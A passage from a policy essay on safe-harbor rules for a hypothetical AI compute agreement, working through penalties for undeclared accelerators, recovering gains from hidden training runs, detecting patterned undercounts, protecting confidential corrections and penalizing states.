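The penalty also has to grow by more each month than the operator earns by waiting. In this case, relief falls by $6 million a month, which raises the penalty by the same amount. If the operator rents out the 6,000 accelerators at $2 an hour and keeps 30 percent as profit, it makes about $2.6 million a month, so it loses money by delaying. But relief stops falling after about seven months, and waiting could then become profitable again. An operator that knowingly delays should therefore also surrender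 the profit it earned from the undeclared chips.

Honest operators might object to paying $9 million for a mistake they reported promptly. The charge gives them a reason to check their leases before filing. But it also means that an operator comparing only the penalties would report a large error only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 15 percent. If inspections were rare, the authority might have to charge less to get such errors reported.

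#### Taking back a hidden training run

The operator's gains from the hidden training run include the model, a lead over competitors and what its researchers learned. The authority can deal with the model directly. If the agreement requires safety tests before release, the operator should withdraw the model until it passes them. If the agreement prohibits training on that scale, the operator should delete the model or put it in storage that inspectors control.

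Inspectors could not be sure that the operator had kept no copy, so they should also require it to offset the hidden computing by leaving some of its accelerators idle, which they can check with electricity meters. The operator's 120,000 accelerators provide 2.88 million accelerator-hours a day, so offsetting the 57.6 million it hid would take 20 days with the whole fleet switched off. Since the operator also gained four months of secret progress, the authority might demand twice that amount, or 40 days.

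However, taking away the gain means the operator loses more by confessing. Suppose it values the model as much as 60 days of its fleet's time, and confessing causes it to lose the equivalent of 100 days. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the hidden run, the operator will prefer to confess only if being caught would idle its fleet for more than 140 days. If the chance is 20 percent, that figure rises to 440 days, and few authorities could shut down a company's data centers for that long.

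Safe-harbor terms alone would therefore probably not lead many operators to confess to well-hidden training runs. They could still help when an operator expected to be discovered, for instance because an engineer had threatened to report the run. In other cases, the authority would have to rely on better detection.

The authority should also check that a confession is complete. Like the partial confessors in the coin-tossing experiment, an operator could admit to one hidden model and conceal a second. Baker and colleagues describe a check that could help. Trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work, and inspectors compare the declared total with physical measurements. If the admitted model accounts for only 40 million of the 57.6 million accelerator-hours, the operator has more to disclose.

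### Operators could exploit the margin for error

If small errors carry no penalty, an operator could deliberately leave 2,000 accelerators off its declaration and report them as a mistake only when inspectors seem likely to find them. If the accelerators are H100s, that is more than two and a half times BIS's threshold. Over a year, they would provide about 17.5 million accelerator-hours.

The safe harbor should therefore waive only the penalty for an error. The operator would still have to correct errors of every size, explain how it had used the chips, and give up any gain from hidden use. It would also lose the waiver if the same cause produced another error the next quarter.

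The direction of the errors may also help inspectors. If honest counts were equally likely to be too high or too low, eight in a row would all be too low only once in 256 times. Real errors are not so evenly balanced, because new chips may arrive before staff enter them in the database, and failed chips may stay in it after technicians remove them. A long series of undercounts should therefore lead to an inspection but not an automatic penalty.

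Some operators would still cheat below the limit. The bigger danger is that many would do so at once. If 30 operators in one country each hid 2,000 accelerators, the country would have 60,000 undeclared accelerators, three times as many as in the hidden training run. An agreement between states would need to limit each country's total errors as well as each operator's.

### Small amendments could hide a pattern

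The authority should total all of an operator's amendments over 12 months when it applies the 2,000-accelerator limit. An operator that adds 400 accelerators every month for a year adds 4,800 in total, even though each amendment is only 0.4 percent of its original declaration.

It should also total the reductions, separately from the increases. An operator might remove 1,000 accelerators from its declaration in March as failed, then add 1,000 in June as newly found. The net change is zero, but 1,000 working accelerators could have spent three months at a secret site. If the serial numbers match, the operator would need to explain why accelerators it had reported as failed were back in its declaration.

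This rule could discourage careful operators from reporting every small error, much as BIS's warning letters can count against exporters that disclose minor violations. When an operator exceeds the annual limit, the authority should therefore inspect it more closely before considering penalties. If the inspection shows that the corrections reflect only ordinary breakdowns and deliveries, the authority should not penalize them.

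### Corrections could reveal secrets

An operator that declares the leased site reveals to the authority where it has spare capacity and perhaps which customer uses it. A competitor could use that information, and a hostile government might want the location of a data center that supports the military. The risk that either would obtain it could keep an operator silent even if the authority imposed no penalty.

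Baker and colleagues warn that verification could compromise sensitive information, and they prefer methods that let inspectors check a claim without seeing the model, data or code behind it. The authority could apply the same principle to corrections. Operators could keep their full lists of serial numbers and disclose only the entries that inspectors chose at random. The authority could publish how many corrections it received in each tier without naming the operators. Those totals would help outsiders judge whether the safe harbor was working. Outsiders cannot make that kind of judgment about BIS's warning letters, which are unpublished.

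Inspectors cannot visit a site without learning where it is. Governments would probably demand an exemption for military data centers, and a state could then move its hidden training runs there. Better cryptography does not solve this. The parties would have to agree on limited access, such as electricity meters outside the building, or accept that the agreement covers only civilian computing.

### Governments cannot be fined like firms

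BIS's November rule suggests what a powerful government might do to another state instead of fining it. In the rule, BIS warns that if countries tolerate evasion, the Commerce Department will consider restricting imports, adding license requirements for advanced chips or lowering those countries' status in the American export-control system. The department could also restrict individual foreign companies involved in the evasion.

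These threats matter most to countries that depend on American chips. They matter less to a country that makes its own, and no foreign government has comparable control over the chips available to the United States. An agreement between major powers would need penalties that affect them more equally. One possibility is to require a violator to switch off some of its accelerators for a time, since every party has accelerators. If a state refused, the others could stop observing their own limits, but that might end the agreement.

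Politics would also influence who received leniency, as it did in South Korea's case. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by letting technical staff apply fixed rules to small errors and ordinary delays, while governments decided only cases of hidden use. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard for verification tools that could also enforce the rules, in which several parties would have to approve any enforcement action.

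States would also need a reason to examine their own companies' declarations. If a government finds that a domestic operator has hidden 20,000 accelerators, the agreement could exempt the government from any penalty if it reports them within 30 days. The operator would still have to give up what it gained. Officials who had ordered the training done on those chips could abuse this exemption by blaming the company. The authority should therefore withhold the exemption until inspectors have interviewed the operator's staff and traced who paid for the chips and who received the model.
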